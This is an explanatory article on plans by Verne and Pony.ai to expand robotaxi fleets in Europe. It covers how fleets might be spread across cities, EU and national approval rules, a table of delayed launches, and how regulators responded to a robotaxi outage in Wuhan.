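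The university's researchers think automated vehicles could benefit the countryside more than the cities, because rural residents have fewer ways to get around. For the same reason, a service failure is harder on rural passengers. A passenger stranded in central Munich can walk to the underground, while one on a country road near Altstätten may have no other transport for hours. A rural operator needs fewer recovery crews to keep traffic moving, but each crew may have a long drive.

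### From 30 cars to 2,000

Popa reports that Verne and Pony.ai want to expand to more than 2,000 robotaxis on European roads. At its launch in April, Verne was talking to 11 other cities in the EU, Britain and the Middle East. In October Pejković put the number at more than 30. He told Pavić that Manchester will get a route between the stadiums of its two rival football clubs. In August Uber promised to name more European markets before the end of the year. Verne is also preparing a much larger funding round, and Pejković expects Uber, the carmaker Kia and Saudi Arabia's investment fund to invest again.

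If Verne spread 2,000 cars evenly over 30 cities, each would get about 67, and with 11 cities each would get about 180. Skogsmo and Beiker's interviewees thought a robotaxi business needs at least a few hundred cars in one city, so Verne will probably have to choose between reaching many cities and making money in a few. Concentrating on a few cities would create fleets large enough to block a city, while spreading the cars over 30 would still leave all 2,000 with the same supplier, so a bad software update could stop a few dozen in each city on the same evening.

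The EU's small-series limit of 1,500 cars a year, which Popa presents as an obstacle to the plan, matters little for a fleet of 2,000, because one approved model could supply the cars within two years. National permission is a bigger obstacle. Croatia cleared the driverless tests under its own rules, and that clearance applies only in Croatia.

The EU wants to make testing across borders easier. According to AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis*, transport ministers were about to approve a simplified "testbed" under which companies would no longer need approval country by country. AFP also reports that European regulations require a safety driver on board. The services then running did have one, but Germany's rules and Croatia's September tests show that the law does not require one in every case.

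A common approval procedure could improve safety as well as save time. At present, an authority in Zagreb may learn that a car behaves badly when it loses its connection, while an authority in Munich approves the same system without knowing this. With a shared file, a company would have to explain a failure only once, and every country could read the explanation. But if the procedure removes national checks without collecting such evidence, a fault could spread to more cities before anybody notices it.

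### Delays, but no Wuhan effect

There is no record of any city or regulator on the Continent delaying, reducing or otherwise changing a robotaxi plan because of the Wuhan outage. Several plans fell behind schedule, but for other known or likely reasons.

| Plan | Promise | Result | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb, paid service | "Soon" | Running since 8 April | No delay |
| Zagreb, driverless service | End of 2026 | Tests since September, public service due in 2027 | City rules must change first |
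| Hamburg, driverless service | By 2026 | Pilot with safety monitors | Approval unlikely before 2027 |
| Eastern Switzerland, cars without safety drivers | Later in 2026 | Road tests in June | No delay announced |

The partners in Zagreb had the least time to react to the Wuhan outage. They could argue that the problem was specific to Baidu, since they use Pony.ai's system and Pony.ai's cars in China kept running. That is a fair reason for not cancelling the launch, especially with an operator in every car, but it does less to justify not explaining how the driverless cars would behave in a similar failure, because they also depend on an operations centre.

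Lahiri is one of the few writers to mention Wuhan in an article about launches in Europe, and draws the opposite lesson from most critics. Lahiri argues that Europe is cautious about unproven software, while China does not let an occasional technical problem slow its progress. The comparison is right about approvals before launch, which involve long procedures for European companies, but wrong about the response to this outage. China stopped issuing new licences for nearly three months and kept Baidu's cars in Wuhan off the road for longer, while no authority on the Continent is known to have paused any tests.
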